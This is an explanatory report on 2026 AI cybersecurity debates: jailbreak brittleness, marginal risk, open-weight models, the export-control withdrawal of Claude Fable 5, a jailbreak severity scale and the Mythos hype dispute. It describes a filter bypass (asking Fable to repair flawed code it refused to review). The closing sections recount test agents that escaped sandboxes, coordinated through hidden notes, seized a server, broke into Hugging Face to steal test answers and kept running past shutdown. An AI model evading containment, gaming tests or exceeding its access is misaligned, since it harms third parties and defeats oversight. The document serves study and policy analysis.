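In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor thought jailbreaks might be fixable, but a year later, in *AI as Normal Technology*, they argued that the brittleness of refusals was inherent and that developers probably couldn't fix it. They made this argument part of a broader policy they call resilience. They think governments should expect dangerous abilities to spread and should strengthen society's defenses, because trying to keep the abilities in a few hands would probably fail. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI itself to help, for example by finding flaws in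 software before attackers do.

### Risk compared with what?

A guardrail's value also depends on what attackers can do without the model. A model protects nobody by refusing to explain something that anyone can find with a search engine. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what existing tools and models make possible.

Narayanan and Kapoor were part of a large collaboration that developed a framework for assessing marginal risk. Assessors consider what attackers could do without the model and which defenses already exist, then count only the risk the model adds. Applying the framework to open models, the two reported in 2024 that the marginal risk was low for automated searches for software flaws but substantial for sexual images made without consent. The second finding counts against openness, and it concerns a present harm of the kind that ethics scholars study.

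If assessors compare each new model only with the one before it, they can approve a long series of small increases in what an attacker can do without ever considering the total. If each of ten releases adds 5%, no single release looks alarming, but together they add about 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). Assessors can avoid this by also comparing each model with the tools available on a fixed date, but then they have to agree on the date.

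### Models that nobody can recall

Marginal risk matters most for open-weight models, because releasing one is irreversible. Many skeptics and ethics scholars still favor openness, because outsiders can examine an open-weight model without a company's permission, and universities and small firms can build on it without depending on a few large companies. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI*, wants public funding for open models whose origins and biases people can inspect. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restricted releases and heavy guardrails could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies while drawing money and attention away from repairing vulnerable computer systems.

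Publishing a model's weights doesn't permit every kind of scrutiny, however. Many developers who publish weights withhold the training data, and training data that can't be checked was one of the main complaints in the parrots paper.

Many safety researchers fear open-weight models because anyone can strip out the guardrails. Siddiqui and colleagues explain that retraining a model to stop refusing works because refusal training mostly suppresses an ability without removing it. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is more promising, but developers would have to identify nearly all of it, and a model may still infer some of the missing knowledge from harmless material.

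The danger depends on how capable open-weight models are, and in 2026 the best of them were months behind the best closed ones. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has built open models, put the delay at 6 to 18 months in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He wrote this in April, just after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. Lambert calls the delay a blessing because it leaves time to watch what the leading models can do while a useful open ecosystem still exists. In June, Schneier assumed open models were less than a year behind.

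Anyone who downloads a model also needs hardware to run it. Lambert roughly estimated that running a model as large as he guessed Mythos to be would take about 100 Nvidia H100 chips and cost around $10,000 a day. Most teenagers couldn't afford that, though governments and rich criminal gangs could.

The delay may be shorter for hacking than for AI in general. Lambert expects open models to stay fairly close in programming, because developers can train them on the huge amount of public code. Much also depends on the harness, the ordinary software that connects a model to its tools and manages their use. Schneier reports that a company in Prague used a more sophisticated harness and a much smaller, cheaper model to reproduce the few hacking abilities of Mythos that outsiders could verify.

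Even Lambert accepts that hacking might be a red line beyond which releasing a text model becomes "morally grey". He thinks image generators crossed their first red line some time ago, because people use open ones to make sexual deepfakes. But he opposes a general ban, since a country that stopped building the best open models would lose its influence over them to a country that kept building them.

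Nearly everyone in this argument has something to gain. The companies that warn about open models often sell closed ones, and many defenders of openness build open models or depend on them. The computer scientist Yoav Artzi complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that self-interest on all sides has co-opted the discussion and at times seems to keep it deliberately shallow.

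### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

A model that runs on a company's own servers can become unavailable in an evening, as Claude Fable 5 did, but no government can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only selected organizations could use, but much stronger guardrails against helping with hacking and biology. When a filter flagged a request as possibly dangerous, an older, weaker model answered instead. Anthropic deliberately set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, with a larger safety margin than in any of its earlier releases.

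Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors (Masnick, 2026), soon reported a way past the filters. Anthropic showed their report to Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first program to reward people for reporting security flaws. She described it in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security. The researchers gave Fable code with flaws that were either publicly known or planted for the test. Fable refused to review the code for security problems, but they got it to repair the code, and with some manual work they made scripts to test the repairs. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker might use the same output to learn where the flaws are.

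On Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department put Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. Under US rules, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology counts as an export even inside the United States, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Because Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality on the spot, it switched both models off for everyone.

Accounts differ on how the report led to the order. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, said that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Tsai (2026) reproduces that statement and a *Wall Street Journal* report that traced the order to conversations between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and officials including the Treasury secretary. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, *AI #173*) says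 that Amodei tried to explain why he saw no need to shut the model down, and that the conversation went badly.

Politics may have played a part. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) relays an unnamed Axios source's claim that Anthropic had inflamed tensions by consulting Moussouris, whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat". But the government may have had more evidence than Amazon's report. *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks*, AInauten's summary of a WIRED story, says the National Security Agency had found ways to disable some of the safeguards.

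More is known about what Fable revealed, mostly from Anthropic. Anthropic reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do that too, even its small Haiku 4.5. If Anthropic is right, those answers added almost no risk.

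That doesn't settle whether the guardrails were good enough. Amazon's test used known and planted flaws, so it couldn't show whether the same approach would have revealed flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says the approach didn't expose the ability to find such flaws, but that doesn't show that it never could. Moussouris writes that the finding was not a guardrail bypass, whereas Anthropic treats it as a minor jailbreak that reached only requests it blocks out of caution.

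### How the groups judged the order

Security specialists were the most united. About 100 of them signed an open letter, organized by Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the controls took tools away from defenders. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they also called Fable's protections so aggressive that people in the field had joked about them on launch day.

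AI Village, which has run public red-teaming events at the DEF CON hacker convention, helped draft the letter. In *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026), the group says it understands the government's worry that determined attackers can get past guardrails. But it considers this a fundamental limitation of language models, so a rule demanding perfect resistance would be impossible to apply consistently.

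The safety side had more sympathy for the government. Anthropic itself had decided that the model was too dangerous to release without guardrails. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if people could easily get past the guardrails, Fable might pose a risk that would prompt intervention in any other technology, but it leaves open whether the guardrails were that weak. Others who worry about catastrophe were glad the government acted on a dangerous model at all, but objected that the order came without warning or clear terms.

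The skeptic Ed Zitron thought Anthropic deserved what happened. In a newsletter passage that a reader quoted beneath Schneier's essay, he calls the episode "a reaping/sowing for the ages" and describes Fable as just another large language model, which Anthropic had sold through scaremongering. Zitron and the Center for AI Safety both judged Anthropic by its own warnings, the Center because they might be true and Zitron because he thought they were fantasy.

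Schneier thought that the order would do little good in any case. At best it would delay the problem until other models caught up, and the delay would be useful only if governments used it to coordinate. He saw no mechanism for that. Apart from jailbreaks, he also doubted guardrails because nobody can list everything a model ought not to do, and a resourceful model will find whatever the list left out. For example, if an airline's website says a flight is full, a model asked to book a seat might hack the airline. He said that, as far as anyone knew, AI had not yet done anything like this.

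People who disagreed about the danger often agreed on how the government should decide whether to block a model. In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who favors closer scrutiny of AI, told CyberScoop that there might be grounds for restricting some models and called on Congress to pass rules for testing and approving them. He also questioned whether hostility toward Anthropic had driven the decision. AI Village accepted that governments may regulate their companies but asked for a more open process.

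### What the repair cost

The government let some US organizations resume using Mythos 5 on June 26. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter. Anthropic says the filter stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming.

Moussouris had predicted this before the return, writing that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behavior and that any attempt would make the model worse for defense, because defenders need it to repair code. Her argument has the same structure as the phishing example. An honest engineer and an attacker can submit the same code with the same request, and the model can't determine which of them owns the system the code runs on.

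In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complains that the organizations most in need of help will mostly never qualify for Mythos, so they have to use a model that falls back to a weaker one when their work triggers a filter. She adds that attackers can use foreign or open-weight models instead. Guardrails later hindered investigators at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, as they studied a break-in by OpenAI's models. Still, Moussouris wants to abolish only the guardrails most likely to hinder defenders and raise computing costs.

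Anthropic partly agrees with her about context. Its list of what Fable's filters should block includes techniques that security testers use every day, such as breaking into a client's system with permission. Anthropic says the difference between legitimate and harmful use is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". The text of a request doesn't reliably show this, so for now Fable blocks such work for everyone, and Anthropic gives the less restricted model to organizations it trusts. Vetting customers is a defense outside the model, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's advice. But it also lets a private company decide who gets the best tools, which is the concentration of power that the Stimson Center warned about.

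### A scale for jailbreaks

The Fable dispute was so confused partly because the industry had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. After the model returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, that it had been working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders score each jailbreak on four criteria.

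| Count | What graders ask | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond their existing tools? | No further | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
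| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker learn of it? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

Graders add the four scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, they stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0. Capability gain is another name for marginal risk, which Narayanan and Kapoor used to criticize the industry's approach to safety. It is now the first criterion in an industry standard.

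Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021, to show how a jailbreak's severity depends on what other tools can already do. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. The same finding today would score zero, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would also score zero for capability gain. But graders may raise a level when a jailbreak exploits a fundamental ability that will take a long time to patch, and Moussouris believed this one could not be patched without harming defense. Careful graders could therefore disagree about the case that prompted the scale.

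The scale has the same weakness as marginal risk, since a jailbreak's grade can fall as rival models catch up, even if an attacker can do as much damage with it as before. Scoring discoverability also lets a company keep a grade down by keeping the finder quiet, though it makes sense to treat a secret jailbreak as less urgent than a public one.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale and want other developers to join the work and extend it to other catastrophic risks. They eventually want an independent organization to do the grading, because companies have an incentive to understate how serious a jailbreak is. OpenAI was not among the partners Anthropic first named. Fortune (2026) suggested that this may show how much the two companies distrust each other.

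## Was the alarm over Claude Mythos hype or a fair warning?

Fable 5 had such strict filters because of an announcement Anthropic had made two months earlier. On April 7, 2026, the company introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at breaking into software to release to the public. A *New York Times* columnist imagined teenagers hacking the local power grid. Mashable's *Is Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing a PR stunt?* (2026) reported that within days the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury had called bank chiefs to an emergency meeting. Skeptics called the announcement a publicity stunt.

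Some critics thought Anthropic's claims were inflated. Others complained that it hadn't published enough for anyone to judge them, which even someone who suspected the claims were true could say. The complaint about missing evidence has held up better.

### What Anthropic announced

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that uses the flaw to crash the machine, steal from it or take control of it. Anthropic said that Mythos was far better than earlier models at both finding flaws and exploiting them. Much of the later argument went wrong because people treated these two abilities as one.

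Anthropic gave three examples of flaws that developers had already fixed. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let attackers crash machines remotely. A flaw in the video software FFmpeg had gone undetected for 16 years, although automated tests had run the faulty line five million times. In Linux, Mythos combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

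Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon and wanted defenders to fix the most important software first. It also said it needed better safeguards before it could offer such a model widely. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's testers worried most about Mythos's ability to turn a flaw into a finished attack.

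Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners: the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, and seven technology companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, donated $4 million to open-source security groups, and promised a public report within 90 days. Anthropic's Logan Graham said in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) that the company needed to speak publicly because the security industry had to understand what might be coming.

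The detailed figures came from Anthropic's own security researchers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared Mythos with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at exploiting known flaws in part of the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181. In a broader test on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos took full control of ten fully patched programs, which neither Opus 4.6 nor a smaller Anthropic model managed to do. Some Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos for an attack in the evening and had a working one by morning.

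The team admitted that outsiders would find some of its claims hard to verify. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so describing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published a hash of each report it was withholding, which is a short fingerprint computed from the text. Once Anthropic releases a report, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed since April, but a match doesn't show that the claims were correct.

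### Khlaaf's missing figures

Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and a former safety engineer at OpenAI. She wanted to know how often Mythos reported flaws that weren't there, how it compared with existing security tools, and how much of the checking people did by hand.

The answers would change what "thousands of vulnerabilities" means. If Mythos raised a hundred false alarms for every real flaw, anyone using it, including a criminal, would need a large team of experts to sort them. If existing tools could have found the same flaws for the same money, Mythos would add little risk. And if Mythos needed experts to guide it, the teenager in the *Times* column would fail without their help.

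Anthropic reported that its contractors had checked 198 of Mythos's reports by hand. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. In their essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and David Lie called this impressive but incomplete, because it doesn't show how often Mythos had flagged sound code. The contractors saw reports that had already passed earlier checks, including one by another copy of Mythos, so their agreement is weak evidence of how many bad reports the model originally produced.

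The objection is weaker for memory errors, in which a program reads or writes in the wrong part of the computer's memory. Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe are of this kind. Standard tools detect these errors automatically when the program runs, and the team says this is why it had seen no false positives in FFmpeg. The tools don't detect flaws in a program's logic, such as a login page that admits the wrong person.

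Anthropic said that Mythos had found nearly all the flaws without any human steering. Tenable, a security company and Glasswing participant, gave people more of the credit after spending more than 500 hours testing the model. Its paper *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the best results to a combination of the model, a purpose-built harness, background information and expert oversight. Tenable sells security services, so it has a reason to stress expertise. Still, Anthropic's untrained engineers worked at an AI company, so their success doesn't show what a teenager could do.

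Besides asking for figures, Khlaaf told Mashable that the language was "purposely vague" and questioned whether Anthropic was trying to attract investment. In AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she adds that withholding the model let the company present itself as putting safety first while keeping experts from validating its claims. The missing figures don't prove a motive. But the unpatched flaws are a reason to keep only the details secret, and Anthropic could have published the totals and a false-alarm rate without helping attackers.

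Schneier and Lie made much the same demand without the accusation. They wanted independent audits, mandatory disclosure of overall performance, and funded access for academics. They compared the announcement to a highlight reel from a film nobody had been able to watch, but wrote that "none of this is an indictment of Anthropic".

Schneier and Lie also thought the danger might be greater than Anthropic knew, which was partly why they wanted more evidence. Mythos probably works best on popular software that resembles its training data, and worse on medical devices or industrial controls. An attacker who knows those systems well could make up for the model's weaknesses, and about 50 organizations cannot match the expertise of the whole research community.

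### "We were played"

Soon after the announcement, Marcus told readers not to panic. He argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that Anthropic had made the test easier than real life, that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models.

Marcus was right that the test was easier, at least for the most quoted result, the figure of 181. Anthropic ran the Firefox experiment without the browser's sandbox, a barrier that keeps an attack on the browser from reaching the rest of the computer. A working exploit in that experiment would not have been enough to take over someone's laptop. But the criticism doesn't apply to everything Anthropic claimed. Carlini and colleagues describe another browser attack, in which Mythos combined four flaws and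 escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

The argument that Mythos was only an incremental improvement has held up less well. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, made it in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, citing a well-known security benchmark on which Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% and Mythos 83.1%. He called that solid progress but not a nightmare. He also noticed that Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 in almost the same words, citing "over 500" flaws for that model and "thousands" for Mythos. But a score that is already high has little room to rise. In the Firefox experiment, Opus 4.6 produced 2 exploits and Mythos produced 181, so the size of the leap depends heavily on the test.

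Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tried to get around this by combining about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to build exploits. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that Mythos was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released soon after Mythos, was about 3 months ahead. For exploits, the Mythos result contradicts Marcus's earlier claim on X that the model was "not some off-trend exponential gain".

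He may still have been right about the model's general ability. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports a calculation by the writer Ramez Naam in which Mythos broke Anthropic's own trend but not the industry's. On this account, Claude had lagged behind OpenAI's models and was now narrowly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, disputed that the calculation meant much.

Marcus's conclusion was also milder than his headline. He felt "played" only "to a certain degree", and he thought the demonstration proved a need to "get our regulatory and technical house in order". Schneier was blunter in an interview than in his essay with Lie. The interview's title, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"*, quotes him, and he said that many smaller models were just as capable, a claim that depends on a kind of experiment that is easy to misread.

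### Finding a flaw that someone has pointed out

Aisle, a company that uses AI to find security flaws, ran the experiment. Its researcher Stanislav Fort tested eight existing models on a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had featured in its announcement, and all eight detected it. Newport also cited the head of Hugging Face as reporting that small open-weight models had recovered much of Mythos's analysis. A reader pointed out beneath Newport's essay that this report was based on Aisle's results, so Newport had counted the same experiment twice.

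The same reader quoted a caveat from Aisle's own report. Aisle had given the models the flawed function directly, often with a hint about what to look for. A function is a small section of a program, and a large program has thousands of them. Aisle acknowledged that its results were an upper limit on how the models would do if they had to search by themselves.

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of which contains a serious flaw. A small model flags the flawed function 90% of the time, but it also flags 5% of the sound ones. If it is shown only the flawed function, it seems highly accurate. If it has to search the whole program, it will probably flag the real flaw, but it will also raise about 500 false alarms, with nothing to show which report is correct. A test that uses only flawed code can't reveal this problem, because a model that flagged every function would get a perfect score.

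Aisle replied that a well-designed harness narrows the search in the same way. Anthropic's harness did narrow it by having Mythos rank a program's files by how likely they were to contain flaws, then having separate copies examine different files. But Mythos did the ranking itself, with no hints about the flaw. Searching OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be. Aisle's experiment is comparable only to that run, because it left out the rest of the search.

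Recognizing a flaw is also different from building an attack that exploits it, and Anthropic had been most worried about Mythos's ability to build attacks. The small models' results therefore don't refute Anthropic's main reason for caution. They do cast doubt on how much of an advance Mythos was at finding flaws, and on that point a good part of the skeptics' argument still holds.

### The British test

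Khlaaf had complained that Anthropic hadn't allowed even a limited release for independent evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did get access and published its results within days of the announcement. Most researchers still had no access, but Anthropic was no longer the only source of evidence.

In one of the institute's two kinds of test, capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos succeeded at 73% of expert-level exercises. Before April 2025, no model had been able to complete any exercise at that level.

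The institute had also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker needs 32 steps to take it over, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. But it failed to complete another simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment.

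These networks were easier targets than most real ones. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but would not say whether it could get past good defenses. Those limits support Marcus's advice not to panic. The results also show that the improvement Anthropic reported was real.

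A few weeks later, GPT-5.5 seemed to have caught up. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that it had finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, and that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. Then the institute tested a newer version of Mythos. The table combines AISI's first results with those in its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which gives a slightly higher figure for GPT-5.5.

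| Model | The Last Ones, attempts completed | Cooling Tower, attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | none |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Epoch AI says Glasswing's members had the stronger version. People who said GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos weren't necessarily wrong, but they were comparing it with a weaker version. With only ten attempts, luck alone would produce a gap as large as 3 against 6 more than a third of the time, even if the two versions of Mythos were equally good at The Last Ones. The case that Mythos was well ahead rests more on Cooling Tower and Epoch AI's collection of benchmarks.

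### What the defenders found

After the announcement, software makers disclosed far more flaws. Epoch AI's count of high-severity and critical vulnerabilities at 21 notable organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. A report on Firefox showed more security bugs in April than in the previous 15 months combined, according to the summary in Gwern's *'Claude Mythos AI' directory*, a list of writing about the model. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos as good as elite human researchers, though it found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that Mythos and other leading models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

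So the flaws were real and numerous. It is less clear that finding them required Mythos, because Glasswing also brought up to $100 million worth of computing to the search. Companies that suddenly spend that much on looking for flaws will find more of them even with last year's model. Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to show whether the model or the spending was responsible. Khlaaf was therefore right to ask for a comparison with existing tools, and two months later nobody had a good answer.

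The best natural comparison between Mythos and earlier AI tools came from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had already searched the code with several such tools, so most of the flaws that were easy to find were gone. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was more advanced at finding flaws than the earlier tools. Curl is a single project, and an unusually well-checked one, but this is the sort of test the critics had asked for.

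The maintainers of curl and the internet company Cloudflare both said Mythos raised few false alarms overall. Epoch AI thinks this may be Mythos's main advantage at finding flaws, since a model that can build an exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real. Mythos would then be useful even if it found nothing that older models would miss, because people would waste less time on bad reports. These reports are a favorable answer to Khlaaf's question, but they are users' impressions rather than the false-alarm rate she wanted.

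Some security specialists thought that Anthropic had worried about finding flaws when the harder problem was fixing them. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, said in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots*, that his industry had never had trouble finding flaws and had many it hadn't fixed. He pointed to Anthropic's own figure that more than 99% of the flaws it had found were unpatched. That figure overstates the backlog because many reports hadn't yet reached the developers. But a surge of new reports makes his point more urgent, because attackers can use any flaw that defenders know about but haven't fixed.

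Anthropic's prediction that other companies would soon have similar models came true within weeks, so holding Mythos back gained less time than its partners had expected. Some critics noted that GPT-5.5 went on general sale without causing a catastrophe. That is evidence against the most frightening columns, but less clearly against Anthropic, which had warned of what could happen without safeguards. GPT-5.5 had guardrails that took British experts about six hours to break, and defenders had begun patching vulnerabilities.

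Anthropic became more willing to sell the technology. In April it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available. By June it was selling Fable 5 with filters, and in October it opened its most capable models, with fewer filters, to security professionals who pass its checks. Marcus became less worried, although most of the evidence on exploits supported more concern. He first told Mashable that it was too soon to know whether Mythos was a new type of threat, but within about a week he was calling it "nowhere near as scary" as it had seemed. Zitron was still unimpressed in June.

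### Did safety researchers want the evidence too?

Many people who worry about AI's dangers accepted Anthropic's account and argued about what it implied. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) urged policymakers to look beyond criminal misuse and treat the model as a warning about AI escaping human control. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) found the restriction reasonable.

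On the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many people concerned about AI catastrophe write, a professional security tester argued in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* that a firm conclusion would need more data. The tester noted that reported vulnerabilities had already reached a record in 2025, before Mythos, and that specialists were already relying heavily on older models. Another post on the forum, *Against credulous AI hype*, criticized the podcaster Rob Wiblin's account of Mythos for offering hype instead of analysis. It argued that better tools for finding flaws should make it easier to keep new models under control, as Anthropic had suggested.

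Safety researchers have wanted outside verification for years. Bengio asked for it when he signed the pause letter in 2023, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to grade jailbreaks. Skeptics and safety researchers therefore both want documentation, at least in principle, but they may disagree about who should check it. Anthropic had outside reviewers for its Mythos risk report and asked them to comment on whether its redactions were appropriate. This protects secrets, but readers have to trust the reviewers and Anthropic's choice of them. Khlaaf, Schneier and Lie wanted evidence that the wider research community could examine.

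### The cryptography statement

The same problem returned on December 5 with a discovery that was harder to dismiss. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, withheld their methods, and had told the US government before the announcement.

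This is only indirect evidence about Mythos Preview, because the models were different and the weaknesses were in mathematical methods rather than programs. But it makes it harder to argue that companies invent such abilities to impress investors. Two competitors reached similar results, and *The Record* reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery as new, valid and relevant to algorithms now in use. The companies were calmer than Anthropic had been in April. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

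The British agency's confirmation is strong evidence that the claim is true, but the public still can't judge how serious the weaknesses are. Withholding details is easier to justify here than it was for Mythos's false-alarm rate, because even the name of an algorithm could tell attackers where to look. But the secrecy also did harm. The *Financial Times* reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, yet Bitcoin's price still fell sharply.

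## How did they read the 2026 escapes from test environments?

The argument over Mythos was mostly about what criminals might do with such a model. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well two models could hack, the models escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open models, to steal the test answers. No human had told them to attack the company. Anthropic, Meta and Google later confirmed that their own models had entered other organizations' systems during tests.

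Some commentators said that the models had pursued a goal against their makers' wishes. Others blamed the companies for running dangerous tests with security too weak to stop a hacker, and a smaller number thought that the companies and the press had exaggerated the escapes. Much of the disagreement arose because people assumed that blaming the model means excusing the company.

### Nine weeks of warnings

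The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks based on real software flaws. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that it measures whether a model can turn a reported flaw into a working attack. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking to find out the most the models could do. Nobody jailbroke the models, so the incident is weak evidence of how well guardrails resist attack. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype, which did most of the hacking and which OpenAI says it never intended to release.

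Each model ran as many separate agents, which were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a closed environment cut off from the internet. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) counts 64 days from the first warning an OpenAI team saw to the day the company found the last of the models still running. The table combines its dates with those in OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

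| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 8–13 | An agent with an impossible task tries to get around its internet block. Other agents begin leaving one another notes on an internal server. |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet. An OpenAI team sees some of this, and the notes, but shuts nothing down. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff advise that the test can go on. |
| July 4–5 | The server fails under the agents' activity. Staff discover that agents have taken administrator control of it, and switch it off. |
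| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again. |
| July 10–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, run code on 41 of its server processes and copy four private code collections. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an unknown AI system has attacked it. |
| July 19–21 | OpenAI notices suspicious activity, connects it to the attack, and tells Hugging Face and then the public. |
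| July 23–29 | OpenAI shuts down the research models and finds a last copy still running on July 29. |

Nguyen and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through their improvised message board, and 700 that took part in the break-in. The damage was limited. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. But OpenAI did not notice that something was wrong until three days after Hugging Face had announced the attack. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders in charge of handling incidents had not understood in early July that the message board existed or why it mattered.

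### The other companies' incidents

Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three organizations during tests built by an outside company, Irregular. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access. According to TechSpot, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the models connected to the real internet. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database containing several hundred rows of an organization's real data.

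Anthropic had used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents, but the search missed one. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic published in September, adds a fourth break-in, which an early version of Opus 4.6 carried out in January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In the worst case, according to Paganini's *A New Claude’s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (2026), Mythos 5 spent hours trying to create accounts and find cryptocurrency. It also uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

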